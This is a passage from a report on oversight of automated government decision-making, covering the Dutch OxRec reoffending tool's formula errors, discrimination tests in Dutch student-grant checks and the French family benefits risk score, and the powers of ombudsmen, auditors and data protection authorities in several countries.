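To measure the effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the estimate for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did. For general reoffending, the software's estimate was too low in 75 per cent of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points.

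An error matters most when it moves someone into another category. A person scored at 28 per cent instead of 33 drops from medium to low risk, while a person scored at 34 instead of 39 stays in medium. For general reoffending, about 21 per cent of the combinations ended up in the wrong category, two-thirds of them in one that was too low. For violent reoffending, about 6 per cent ended up in the wrong category.

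These are shares of possible combinations, not of the service's actual recommendations. The simulation counted a very rare combination, such as a married woman with a high income and a long prison sentence for violence, as much as a common one, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower than 21 per cent. Besides the programming errors, the simulation also included the effect of two characteristics that the service had left out of the model.

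One of these was severe mental illness. The service had no data on it when it adopted OxRec, so the software scored everyone as having no such illness and underestimated the risk for those who did. The other was migration background, which the service removed to avoid direct discrimination by giving everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for being a migrant, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose data the developers had used. Removing it properly would have required recalculating all the other weights.

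The Swedish data were themselves a problem because they described 37,100 people who had been in prison at some time between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch service also used OxRec for suspects who had not been convicted. The service also defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently from the developers. For instance, it counted voluntary work as a job, which the original study did not. When researchers tested OxRec on Dutch data, its score for ranking people by risk fell from 0.75 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

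The errors' effect on people is less clear. The service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and probation officers' final judgement matched its result in 78 per cent of cases. The officers might have reached the same view without it. But they saw the result immediately before giving their own conclusion, and a training podcast compared their unaided judgement to tossing a coin. The inspectors also found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate, but did not investigate whether a wrong estimate had changed any advice or sentence.

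The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid considers it impossible to establish this now, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement after the fact. That is probably true of the advice, but not of the scores. The inspectors noted that the service could have retrained the model on data gathered since 2018. If it still has people's answers, it could also run them through the correct formulas and identify everyone whose category was wrong. A convict or lawyer could then decide whether to pursue the case.

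### From the inspectors' warning to the pause

The inspectors told the probation service's directors about their first findings in July 2025, a little over seven years after the service introduced OxRec. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause the tool until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's findings became public. The ministry said a responsible pause needed careful preparation because it changed the daily work of many officers. The inspectorate had called a temporary halt "logical" if the service could not fix the errors soon, but left this out of its numbered recommendations after the service warned of serious practical consequences.

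There is no sign that anyone had pointed out the programming errors before the inspectors did, but their criticism of OxRec's neighbourhood score confirmed an earlier warning. Law professor Gijs van Dijck had written in 2020 that the score could stand in for ethnicity. The service had replied that OxRec contained no ethnic variables, but it had taken no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. The inspectors concluded that the service had not met the strict conditions for using either the neighbourhood score or income level.

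The service and the inspectorate also disagree about whether OxRec is AI. The service thought it was not, because the tool does not keep learning, and so did not prepare for the EU's AI Act. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system, for which most of the act's requirements will apply from August 2030. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. The classification will decide which legal duties apply, but the swapped formulas were an error whether or not OxRec counts as AI.

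The inspectors also examined three tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. They found no errors in the software, but two of the tools had never been validated on Dutch offenders, so the accuracy of their scores in the Netherlands was unknown.

### Audits in Australia, Britain and Sweden

Like the Dutch audit office, audit offices elsewhere have mostly found that agencies had not checked their own systems. In early 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported that about three-quarters of the AI models in use at the tax office lacked a completed data ethics assessment, although the tax office's own policy called for one.

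Britain's National Audit Office raised the question of bias when it audited the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts in 2023. The department used machine learning to pick out possibly fraudulent applications for benefit advances. The auditors found that the department had limited ability to test whether the model treated groups unfairly, partly because claimants did not have to answer questions about their background. As in Rotterdam, evidence of disparities emerged after auditors had pointed out the missing check. An internal analysis from February 2024, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, showed significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

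In 2020, Sweden's national audit office (Riksrevisionen) studied automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driver permits. It found that automation had made decisions cheaper and more uniform, but that the agencies did too little to identify and examine cases with a high risk of error. This finding concerns results as well as procedures, because without such checks an automated system can efficiently approve incorrect claims.

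### Faults that nobody would complain about

OxRec illustrates why complaints aren't enough. A suspect who received a score of 55 per cent could not have known that it should have been 45. Even a lawyer who suspected a mistake would have needed the source code to prove it. In most of the inspectors' combinations the estimate was too low, so the person assessed had no reason to object. Those errors could harm an offender's future victims, who had no way of knowing that a score existed.

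Weak access controls may also harm nobody for years, until an employee alters a program or a mistake in an update goes unnoticed. An auditor can spot the weakness before that happens, whereas an ombudsman would normally hear of it only afterwards, from people who knew their payment was wrong but not why.

Audits can also show that a system is well run, which complaints, or a lack of them, cannot. The fines agency had a written agreement with the vehicle registry on the quality of the registry's service, and regularly monitored its availability, performance and disruptions. Other agencies could copy that arrangement.

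### Checking the records or checking the results

The police's main objection to the nine-algorithm audit was that the auditors had penalised them for poor paperwork. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the justice minister pointed out that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as fully effective. In most of the other cases, the minister said, the police had taken the necessary measures but had not documented them well enough. On this view, better documentation would not change how the software affects residents of heavily patrolled neighbourhoods.

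The auditors replied that they had taken their requirements from existing laws, guidelines and standards, including an international standard for information security. They insisted on records partly because an organisation that logs every change can find out who made a mistake and reverse it. They also addressed results, recommending that agencies compare outcomes between groups of people, both while designing an algorithm and while using it.

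This justifies the failures, because an agency that cannot document a safeguard may lose it when the responsible employee leaves. It is a weaker justification for the passes, because a system could meet the auditors' requirements without evidence that its results were right. The benefits intelligence agency passed, but in October 2022 the government had no figures on how often municipalities acted on its alerts, which can lead them to question someone's welfare payment, or on whether the alerts were correct. The driver-testing agency, which also passed, regularly checks samples of its algorithm's decisions and, according to the government, has found no faults.

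The justice inspectorate examined the police's crime prediction software in 2021 and found the code clear and mostly well written. But well-written software can still learn from skewed crime data, and auditors can't detect that by reading the code alone. They would have to compare the software's predictions with what happened in different neighbourhoods, preferably using a measure of crime that doesn't depend on police patrols, such as a survey of victims.

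An audit based on documents would probably have failed OxRec as well, because the service had not made the legally required privacy assessment. Writing one would have fixed that problem but left the formulas swapped. In 2018 an auditor could have found the swap inexpensively by inventing a handful of offenders, working out their risk by hand from the developers' published formulas, and typing the same details into the service's computer. The inspectors found that the software's estimates were always at least slightly off, so even a few cases would have shown a discrepancy.

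## Testing for discrimination: student grants and benefits in the Netherlands and France

Recalculating OxRec's scores exposed a programming error. But software that works as designed can still send inspectors to one group far more often than to another. An oversight body has to compare groups to notice this, which is difficult when agencies do not record ethnic origin. In the Netherlands, journalists spotted a skewed pattern in checks on student grants before the data protection authority called it discriminatory. In France, campaigners went to court over a risk score that the family benefits fund had used in successive versions since about 2011.

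### How a score can discriminate without a protected trait

Discrimination is direct when an agency treats someone worse because of a protected trait, such as sex or ethnic origin. It is indirect when a seemingly neutral rule puts people with that trait at a disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and appropriate. A risk score can discriminate indirectly through a proxy, a characteristic that often goes together with the protected one. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman and equality body, gives the example of people who regularly send paper letters to a benefits office. They are probably older than average, so a score that counts letters may in effect factor in age.

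In this invented example, an agency pays a supplement to people who have left their parents' home. Its software selects one in ten of those who live near their parents, and nobody else. The software has no information about ethnic origin, but 60 per cent of group A live near their parents, compared with 20 per cent of group B.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive the supplement | 10,000 | 40,000 |
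| Live near their parents | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Selected for a check | 600 | 800 |
| Selection rate | 6% | 2% |
| Checks that find a wrong payment | 120 | 240 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 30% |
| Checked without result, as a share of the group | 4.8% | 1.4% |

People in group A are three times as likely to face a check. A standard test for whether such a gap could be chance divides the difference between the two rates by its expected random variation:

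z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, 2.8 per cent. The result is about 21.7. By convention, statisticians treat a result above 1.96 as unlikely to be due to chance.

The hit rate, the share of checks that find a wrong payment, helps to test a defence the agency might offer, that group A breaks the rules more often. The hit rate is 20 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, so living near one's parents seems to be a weaker sign of cheating in group A. The same formula gives a z of 4.2 for this gap. With a tenth as many checks, z would be only 1.3, too low to rule out chance, so a small agency may be unable to prove whether its score is fair.

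Equal hit rates would not settle the matter either. If checks found a wrong payment in 30 per cent of cases in both groups, 4.2 per cent of group A would still go through a check that found nothing, three times the share in group B. The Défenseur des droits describes several such fairness measures and warns that some are incompatible. If wrong payments are more common in one group, an accurate score will usually select more of its members. The agency could equalise the selection rates only by passing over riskier files in that group or checking lower-risk ones in the other. Statistics can measure this trade-off, but a court or parliament has to decide how much unequal treatment an agency may accept in return for finding more errors.

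### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit files

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported that the benefits office had processed the nationality of childcare benefit applicants in unlawful and discriminatory ways. The authority did not need to compare groups to find this discrimination, because the office had used nationality openly. The ombudsman had criticised the same office in 2017 for cutting off families who used one childminding agency.

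The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, although it did not need them to decide on childcare benefit. It should have deleted them in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. The model that selected applications for manual checks used whether an applicant was Dutch as a factor, and officials also used nationality when searching for organised fraud.

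Nationality is somewhat relevant to entitlement, because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully. But the office could check directly whether a parent meets that condition, and a foreign passport does not make a parent who meets it more likely to misstate childcare hours.

The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. The following April it imposed another fine, of €3.7 million, over a separate blacklist on which the tax administration had recorded about 270,000 people as possible fraudsters, often without good grounds. Both fines came too late to stop the practices they punished. The office had removed nationality from the selection model in October 2018 and had stopped using it to look for organised fraud in February 2019. Journalists had also reported on the use of second nationality before the authority published its findings, so the authority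 was confirming a known fault. It also established that the practice was illegal, which the tax administration could not dismiss as opinion.

### Checks on students who had left home

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a higher grant. DUO, the agency that pays it, sent inspectors to check whether recipients lived at the address they had given. From 2012 the agency used a simple risk profile to decide whom to check. Students scored higher if they were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. Nationality was not a factor in the profile. Officials then chose from the students with high scores.

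Each criterion has some logic. For example, a student who claims to have moved to the next street is more likely to be cheating than one who claims to have moved across the country. But students with a migration background more often attend vocational colleges and live near their parents, so they scored higher even when they had done nothing wrong.

The investigative journalism platform Investico, the higher education press agency HOP and the broadcaster NOS raised the problem in June 2023. They had asked lawyers about students whom DUO had accused of fraud, and about 97 per cent of the clients in those cases had a migration background. The figure was alarming, but it could not show the rate at which DUO selected students of each origin for checks. Calculating that rate requires the number of students of each origin who received the grant and the number DUO checked.

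The education minister suspended the profile that month and commissioned an investigation from the consultancy PwC. In March 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination. DUO does not record students' origin, so Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used grouped data from the national statistics office to compare how often DUO had selected students from different backgrounds. It applied the selection-rate test from the invented example to several hundred thousand students. Those with a non-European migration background were clearly more likely to be selected.

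The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded in November 2024 that the algorithm was discriminatory. It reasoned that selecting by education, age and distance always treats groups differently, so DUO needed a sound justification and had none. DUO had never properly evaluated whether its criteria worked. On this approach, an agency that has not tested its criteria is in the wrong, and campaigners do not have to prove that the criteria were useless.

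This too was a confirmed fault. The authority reached its conclusion 17 months after the journalists' reports and about 12 years after DUO began using the profile.

The government announced unusually generous compensation, setting aside €61 million for more than 10,000 current and former students. It did not first try to establish who had really been living with their parents, because the agency had obtained its evidence through a discriminatory selection. Australia's employment department, by contrast, reviewed its unlawful cancellations one by one and compensated only some of the job seekers.

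### What raises a French family's score

France's national family benefits fund, the CNAF, oversees the local offices that pay child benefit, housing aid, the minimum income and a supplement for low-paid workers. Its software gives each recipient household a risk score every month. The score uses data about recipients and their relatives, according to Amnesty International (2024), which published an English translation of the legal challenge to the scoring system. Some 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children, live in these households.

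The fund's statisticians built the model from nationally representative surveys of recipients' files. The score estimates the likelihood that a household was overpaid by at least €600 over six months. An overpayment may result from fraud or an honest mistake, and the Défenseur des droits points out that no automated system can detect intent. In 2024 the local offices carried out 2.5 million checks of documents and homes, and classified 49,000 files as fraudulent.

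The version introduced in January 2026 has two sets of weights, one for months in which recipients reported their own income and one for months in which the fund filled it in from employers' data, a reform that became general in March 2025. The software combines the two results. *Mémoire en observations*, a brief by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, lists the weights as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 raises the score and one below 1 lowers it.

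| Characteristic of the household | Income reported by the recipient | Income filled in by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Receives more than €250 a month in low-pay supplement | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Receives more than €1,400 a month in benefits | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Has a child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Had two or more changes in minimum income entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Recipient's partner has no work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
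| Earns twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose a hypothetical household starts with a 10 per cent risk, or odds of 1 to 9. It receives more than €250 in low-pay supplement and has a child over 19. With the second set of weights, its odds become 1/9 × 2.6 × 2.1 = 0.61, a risk of about 38 per cent. If the same household had neither characteristic but earned twice the minimum wage, its risk would be about 4 per cent.

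There is a reason for these weights. The supplement and the minimum income depend on earnings that can change from month to month, so recipients have more opportunities to report something late or wrongly than a family that receives only a fixed child benefit. But the score therefore also rises with poverty and unstable work, even for people who report everything correctly.

Each month the fund sends its local offices a list of scored files. The highest-scoring households face an on-site check, often at home, and others have to send documents. Inspectors examine the household's whole situation and can ask banks for its statements. The score prompted nearly 52 per cent of the 91,000 on-site checks in 2024, but only 6.5 per cent of all document and on-site checks under the 2018 model, so it matters most for on-site checks, the most intrusive kind.

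### The challenge before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations asked the fund to abandon the score. The fund did not answer, which under French law counted as a refusal from 16 September 2024. On 15 October the organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the refusal. They argued that the fund was processing far too much personal data, that the score amounted to an automated decision prohibited by European data protection law, and that it discriminated.

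The court asked the Défenseur des droits for observations and received them in October 2025. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) explains that the institution publishes such documents only after the court has ruled, so the observations are still confidential. Everything publicly known about them comes from one of the parties, La Quadrature du Net. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that they confirmed serious discrimination. Its brief adds that the Défenseur saw no legitimate aim that could justify the over-representation of protected groups among high scores.

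Ten more organisations joined the case, bringing the total to 25. On 15 January 2026 the fund published the source code of its new model. The dispute continued because the challenge concerned the earlier model. The claimants therefore added a fallback argument that, even if the fund's refusal had been legal before, the new version had made it illegal. French courts can strike down a regulation that a later change of facts has made unlawful.

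The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026. The case was still pending that April, when the Défenseur des droits finished its report on fraud control. No court has yet found the score discriminatory, so the French case is not a confirmed fault in the same sense as the two Dutch ones.

### The fund's own study of who scores high

The strongest evidence in the case comes from the fund. In October 2025 its statistics department compared the highest-scoring 5 per cent of households with all recipient households in 2024, under both the old and the new model. Single parents, particularly single mothers, were over-represented among the highest scorers, as were unemployed people and low-income households. Couples with at least one foreign partner and households in which the recipient or partner came from outside the EU were also over-represented.

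The fund says it excluded sensitive variables such as gender and nationality when it built the models. It sees this as support for its claim that there is no direct discrimination against certain groups, according to the minutes of an ethics committee meeting on 6 October (CNAF, 2025). But the study found that women and foreign nationals were over-represented, which is consistent with indirect discrimination through proxies.

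The fund gave the study to its ethics committee. Some of the claimants sit on that committee, and they submitted the study to the court. According to La Quadrature du Net, the fund then argued that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. The claimants answer that the study covered every recipient household, so it had no sample to skew. They also calculate that checks prompted by the score reached about 1.9 per cent of households in 2021, nearly all of them in the top 5 per cent of scores.

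A working group of the ethics committee discussed single parents in detail a few weeks later. Its minutes, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), state that 31 per cent of single parents' files contained a long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18 per cent of all files. Single parents accounted for 27 per cent of large and long-lasting overpayments. From these figures, they must head roughly 16 per cent of recipient households (27 × 18 ÷ 31). Under the 2018 model they made up 43 per cent of the top 5 per cent of scores and 49 per cent of the top 1 per cent. This allows a rough version of the selection-rate test:

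| | Single parents | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recipient households | 16% | 84% |
| Files with a long-lasting overpayment | 31% | about 16% |
| Chance of a score in the top 5% | about 14% | about 3% |
| Chance of a score in the top 1% | about 3% | about 0.6% |

The score magnified a real difference between single parents and others. Single parents were about twice as likely to have an overpayment, but four times as likely to be in the top 5 per cent of scores and five times as likely to be in the top 1 per cent.

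That alone does not prove the model treated them unfairly. Small average differences between groups become larger at the extremes of a ranking. If one group is slightly taller on average, for example, it will be overrepresented among the tallest 1 per cent. The fund expects the same effect here, and says that single parents' share of the households checked would fall from about 50 per cent to 40–43 per cent if it checked 5 per cent of households instead of 1 per cent. To find out whether the model overestimates single parents' risk, the fund would have to compare how often checks find overpayments among high-scoring single parents and among other households with the same scores. A lower rate for single parents would mean the model overestimates their risk.

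The fund should be able to do this because it has the results of its past checks, and its representative surveys also cover people with low scores. The working group asked for figures on the checks actually carried out, because local managers may not select files strictly in order of score. It also asked the fund to repeat the single-parent analysis for nationality and disability.

### The justification for targeting poorer households

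The fund accepts that its model concentrates on people with low incomes. In a passage of its January 2026 defence quoted by La Quadrature du Net, it says this happens "by construction", though less so for households with no income. It argues that random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would burden other groups instead. The claimants reply that this construction makes the score discriminatory, because French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability.

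The two sides also disagree about direct discrimination. The fund says it needs to know about income and family situation to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that, but argue that this doesn't justify using the same information to choose whom to investigate. A larger family needs more support, so it is fair to count its children when calculating a benefit, but counting them again to raise its risk score puts the family at a disadvantage. Their argument is weaker where the characteristic is closely connected to errors. Having a grown-up child is one example, because the child may move out or start earning and the parents may forget to report it.

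The choice of target is also open to criticism. The model is designed to find overpayments, although recipients can also get too little. At the October meeting, CNAF explained that recipients or local offices eventually correct 90 per cent of underpayments but only 40 per cent of overpayments. This is a reasonable argument that checks correct more errors when they target overpayments. But the other 10 per cent of underpayments still leave people without money they are owed, and the model does not look for these cases.

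Random checks would avoid most of these problems. If the fund had chosen its 160,000 score-based checks of 2024 at random, about 16 per cent would have involved single parents, instead of 40 or 50 per cent. But at the average rate, only about 18 in 100 checks would have found a long-lasting overpayment. The fund would have to show how much its score outperforms random selection, because whether the unequal burden is necessary depends on the size of that gain.

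### Whether inspectors or the score decide

European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. CNAF says that its score only assists staff and that a person always decides whether to open a check. As evidence, it reports in the November minutes that, under the 2018 model, local offices left 37 per cent of the files that scored 0.9 or higher unchecked for the next 12 months.

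The claimants cite the same minutes against it. Staff see the files in descending order of score, and they almost always check those in the top 1 per cent. La Quadrature du Net argues that calculating the score is therefore the decision. It relies on a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself when lenders drew heavily on it. The ethics committee's working group had also mentioned this ruling and had seen a real risk that a court would apply it to the fund.

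The 37 per cent figure is limited evidence of human judgement, because offices may have left those files alone for lack of inspectors or because they had checked the same households recently. The fund normally waits 12 or 18 months before checking someone again, and it planned to extend this to 24. Neither reason requires anyone to look at a file and disagree with the software. A better measure would be how often a manager with enough staff examined a high-scoring file and decided it did not need a check.

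The Défenseur's staff visited three local offices and found that they have real discretion over some on-site checks but very little over document checks. For on-site checks, the manager lists high-scoring files and chooses among them by his or her own criteria, without having to report these to the national fund. For document checks, staff have to work through the entire list, apart from some files, such as those an office has already checked. National instructions require a full check of every file the algorithm selects.

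The Défenseur des droits also heard that inspectors do not see the score, which is meant to keep them neutral. This protects people during the check but does not affect how they are selected. The institution also learned from complaints that the suspected problem appeared in some inspectors' reports.

The claimants also reply that if the score did not significantly affect who gets checked, it would be useless for its stated purpose, and the fund could not justify processing millions of people's data. If it did, they argue, the legal limits on automated decisions would apply. The fund could rebut this by showing that the score only narrows the choice and that staff then make a meaningful one, but the 37 per cent figure does not establish that.

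### Secrecy and the risk of gaming

For years the fund refused to release the code it was using because it said people could exploit it to avoid checks. In 2023 it gave La Quadrature du Net partial versions of older models. La Quadrature du Net notes that on 20 January 2026 the fund was still defending the secrecy of the version at issue in the case, although it had published the new version five days earlier.

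The fund published the code on its website, which weakens its argument considerably, because an agency that believed disclosure would ruin its model would be unlikely to do that. Many of the characteristics are also hard to manipulate. Parents cannot make a child younger, and few workers would give up a supplement they need in order to lower a score. Someone who hides a partner or an income to lower their score is already committing the fraud that inspectors look for. Disclosure is riskier for a rule that looks for a specific trick, such as several claims with the same bank account, because fraudsters could open another account.

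By April 2026 the fund had published the variables of both the 2018 model and the new one, so outsiders can check which characteristics raise a score. They still need data about recipients to find out whom the models affect. The study of those effects reached the court because claimants had obtained it through the ethics committee.

### What French oversight bodies had noticed before

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, knew about the score from the start, having authorised the fund in March 2010 to process personal data to choose which accounts to check. The claimants' exhibits included that authorisation but no later CNIL finding against the score. The CNIL could not have assessed the 2018 model or the tests of its effects when it gave the authorisation, because neither existed yet.

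The Défenseur des droits had come closer to the problem. In a 2017 report, it criticised the growing use of linked databases to detect benefit fraud and regretted that the benefits bodies preferred more efficient checks to prevention. According to the 2026 report that succeeded it, most of the 2017 report dealt with what happened to people during and after a check, including officials treating honest mistakes as fraud. A follow-up in 2019 found that officials still had trouble telling mistakes from fraud. In 2020 the Défenseur published a general warning that algorithms could automate discrimination.

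The Défenseur des droits had few complaints to work with. Its report *Algorithmes, systèmes d’IA et services publics* (2024) explains that people usually contest the outcome of a decision, because they cannot see the process that led to it. The report concentrated on human involvement and transparency, and left the risk of discrimination for later work. It appeared in October 2024, the month the claimants went to court.

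Others had already examined the fund's methods by then. The sociologist Vincent Dubois co-wrote a study of its checks in 2016 and a book on the subject in 2021. Lighthouse Reports, which had also analysed Rotterdam's welfare model, published an investigation of the French score in December 2023. If the Conseil d'État agrees with the claimants, the Défenseur will have helped confirm, about 14 years after the fund began using the score, discrimination that outsiders had already identified.

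### What the Défenseur found at other benefits bodies

In its April 2026 report, the Défenseur left the family benefits score out of its analysis of discrimination because the case was pending. It did examine the algorithms of the health insurance, pension and farmers' funds, and its findings there may be new. All three funds used characteristics connected to protected traits, such as age, sex or family situation, but none could provide an analysis of whom their algorithms targeted when the Défenseur asked for one.

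The health insurance fund had ruled out any risk of discrimination without studying it. Its algorithm selects only from people who receive help with supplementary health insurance, all of whom have modest incomes. Staff first request 12 months of bank statements for everyone in the household, and find an irregularity in around 8 per cent of cases. The Défenseur des droits doubted that such a low rate could justify the intrusion. The farmers' fund had removed nationality as a variable because of concerns about discrimination, but could not explain why the remaining variables were acceptable.

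Data protection law requires the funds to complete an assessment before they process risky data. Some had not completed it, had completed it late, or had left discrimination out of it. This is a missing safeguard, like the ones the Dutch auditors found, and does not prove that any of the three algorithms discriminates.

The Défenseur recommended that the funds regularly compare groups, including combinations such as single mothers on low incomes, and always select some cases for checking at random. Without random checks, a fund cannot tell how many errors it misses among people with low scores. The health insurance fund already selects some files at random to see whether its algorithm still works, and could use the same files to compare error rates between men and women or between age groups.

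## Obtaining access and making a finding bind

The Défenseur des droits could only recommend that the three French benefits agencies find out whom their algorithms selected. To do more, an oversight body needs access to the material that would show a fault and needs the agency to act on the body's findings, but few oversight bodies can compel both.

### From public notices to the running system

The table lists seven kinds of access, from the least an agency can give to the most.

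| Access | Faults it can reveal | A case that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Public notices | An agency automates decisions without telling people | The information commissioner's search of 23 Australian agencies' websites |
| Internal documents | Officials overlooked a warning or never ran a check | The emails about job seekers' cancelled payments |
| Legal advice | The agency has reason to doubt its own authority | Robodebt |
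| Staff under oath | The files are incomplete or misleading | The Royal Commission's hearings on Robodebt |
| Business rules and source code | The program departs from the law or from its own design | The swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch reoffending tool |
| Decision records in bulk | Errors or unequal treatment across a whole group | The Dutch checks on student grants |
| The running system | Wrong or skewed results that the code and old files do not explain | Rotterdam's fraud model |

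The access an oversight body needs depends on the kind of error. In the job seekers' case, a public act and the agencies' instructions were enough to show that the cancellations were unlawful, and the source code would have added little. The inspectors who examined OxRec probably would not have found the swapped formulas by reading policy documents alone.

Sworn testimony helps when the important event was a conversation. An ombudsman who read only the finished advice on Robodebt would not have known what an official had told the lawyer beforehand. The Commonwealth Ombudsman can also examine witnesses on oath, but its 2017 investigation relied on briefings, documents and a visit to the department.

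Code shows what a program would do with a given file, but reviewers need records to find out which files it actually received and what happened to them. They need both to assess the French family benefits score.

An investigator with access to the running system can enter details of invented people who differ in one respect, such as age, and compare the results. This also catches faults that arise outside the code, for example when another database supplies the wrong date. An agency may reasonably object that test cases could disrupt a live service or leave false records. Testing a separate copy that matches the version in use avoids these problems. In Rotterdam, journalists rather than the city's auditors tested the model.

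### What four oversight bodies may do

Most of the bodies discussed so far can get into the files. They differ much more in what they can do afterwards.

| Power | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Dutch Court of Audit | Dutch data protection authority | Défenseur des droits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compel evidence | Yes, including sworn testimony and the agency's legal advice | Yes, from central government bodies | Yes, where personal data are involved | Yes, except for some state secrets; a judge can enforce the demand |
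| Enter premises | Yes, an agency's offices | Yes, central government offices | Yes | Yes, though an agency can object and a judge then decides |
| Order a halt | No | No | Yes, by banning the use of personal data | No; it can make a formal demand and publish a report if the agency ignores it |
| Fine | No | No | Yes, including public bodies | No; it can propose a settlement payment in some discrimination cases |
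| Go to court | Only to enforce a demand for evidence or settle a dispute about its own powers | No general right | Rarely needs to, because an agency that rejects an order has to appeal | Can submit observations in other people's cases |

Of the four bodies, only the Dutch data protection authority can stop a system, and only on grounds connected with personal data, so it could not have ordered an agency to apply the word "may" correctly. The Défenseur is in an unusual middle position because it cannot start the case against the family benefits score, but the judges who will decide that case have its observations.

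Oversight bodies also need staff who can use their formal powers. The Dutch government gave the data protection authority €1 million in 2023 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, and planned to raise this to €3.6 million by 2026. In Australia, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) calls the Commonwealth Ombudsman's oversight of automation a "very limited safeguard", because the office has few resources and no mandatory rules to enforce. Kate Chaney is an independent member of the Australian parliament, and the paper sets out the policy behind a bill she introduced later in 2026.

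### Finland's automated tax decisions

Finland's Tax Administration used to settle many tax matters without an official taking part. After complaints about mistakes in automated assessments, Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Maija Sakslin examined whether the law allowed this. In November 2019 she concluded that the practice did not meet the constitution's requirements. No act specified precisely enough when a computer could decide. The constitution also makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, and it was unclear who was answerable for a decision that no official had seen.

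Finnish ombudsmen can have an official prosecuted for breaking the law, which most ombudsmen elsewhere cannot. But Sakslin's conclusion did not cancel any assessments, and the Tax Administration kept its automated process while the government prepared legislation. Her objection carried weight partly because parliament's constitutional law committee was raising the same problem with bills about the migration service, and a government that wanted to automate decisions would eventually have to satisfy that committee.

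General rules took effect on 1 May 2023, nearly three and a half years after Sakslin's decision. An agency may now automate a decision only if nothing in it calls for case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. People must have written the program's rules in advance, which excludes machine-learning models. In most cases, someone who disagrees with the result must be able to ask the agency for a free review. The agency must also publish its formal decision to start using the system.

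Taxpayers had complained about errors, but the ombudsman's office turned those complaints into a question about the whole tax system. This is close to a discovered fault, although the committee, working in parallel, also saw it.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From May 2014, Polish job centres placed every unemployed person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer assigned the profile using 24 pieces of information, taken from registration and an interview, to estimate how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. People in the third profile, rated hardest to place, could not get most kinds of training and job subsidy. Clerks could change the assigned profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, and unemployed people had no right to appeal.

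The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published a critical study in 2015. The following year Adam Bodnar, Poland's ombudsman (the Commissioner for Human Rights), challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal. The constitution lets the commissioner do this without waiting for an individual case to reach the courts. The Supreme Audit Office examined how the profiles worked in practice and reported in 2018 that they were ineffective and could lead to unequal treatment.

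On 6 June 2018 the tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in an act what data job centres could collect for profiling, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government abolished the profiles in 2019, five years after introducing them.

The tribunal did not decide whether the profiles discriminated. The government could have put the same 24 items into an act and carried on, but the auditors' evidence that the system did not work well gave it little reason to do so. The legal challenge and the audit therefore probably achieved more together than either would have alone. The Polish bodies confirmed a fault that campaigners had already pointed out.

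### Australia's missing auditor

The Royal Commission into Robodebt made two recommendations in July 2023 that would have helped Australia's oversight bodies examine automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 asked the federal government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain on their websites how the automated process works, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions, including the technology, fairness, bias and ease of use.

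iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted both that November. But it was only promising to "consider" these changes, so it could keep its promise without passing a law or setting up an auditor.

A public consultation on the framework ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, a short summary of the results, reports 41 public submissions, 20 survey responses and eight roundtable meetings. Participants wanted agencies to monitor and audit their systems and to let humans correct wrong decisions. None of the survey respondents thought that automated decisions should have looser rules than human decisions, although a survey that small cannot represent public opinion.

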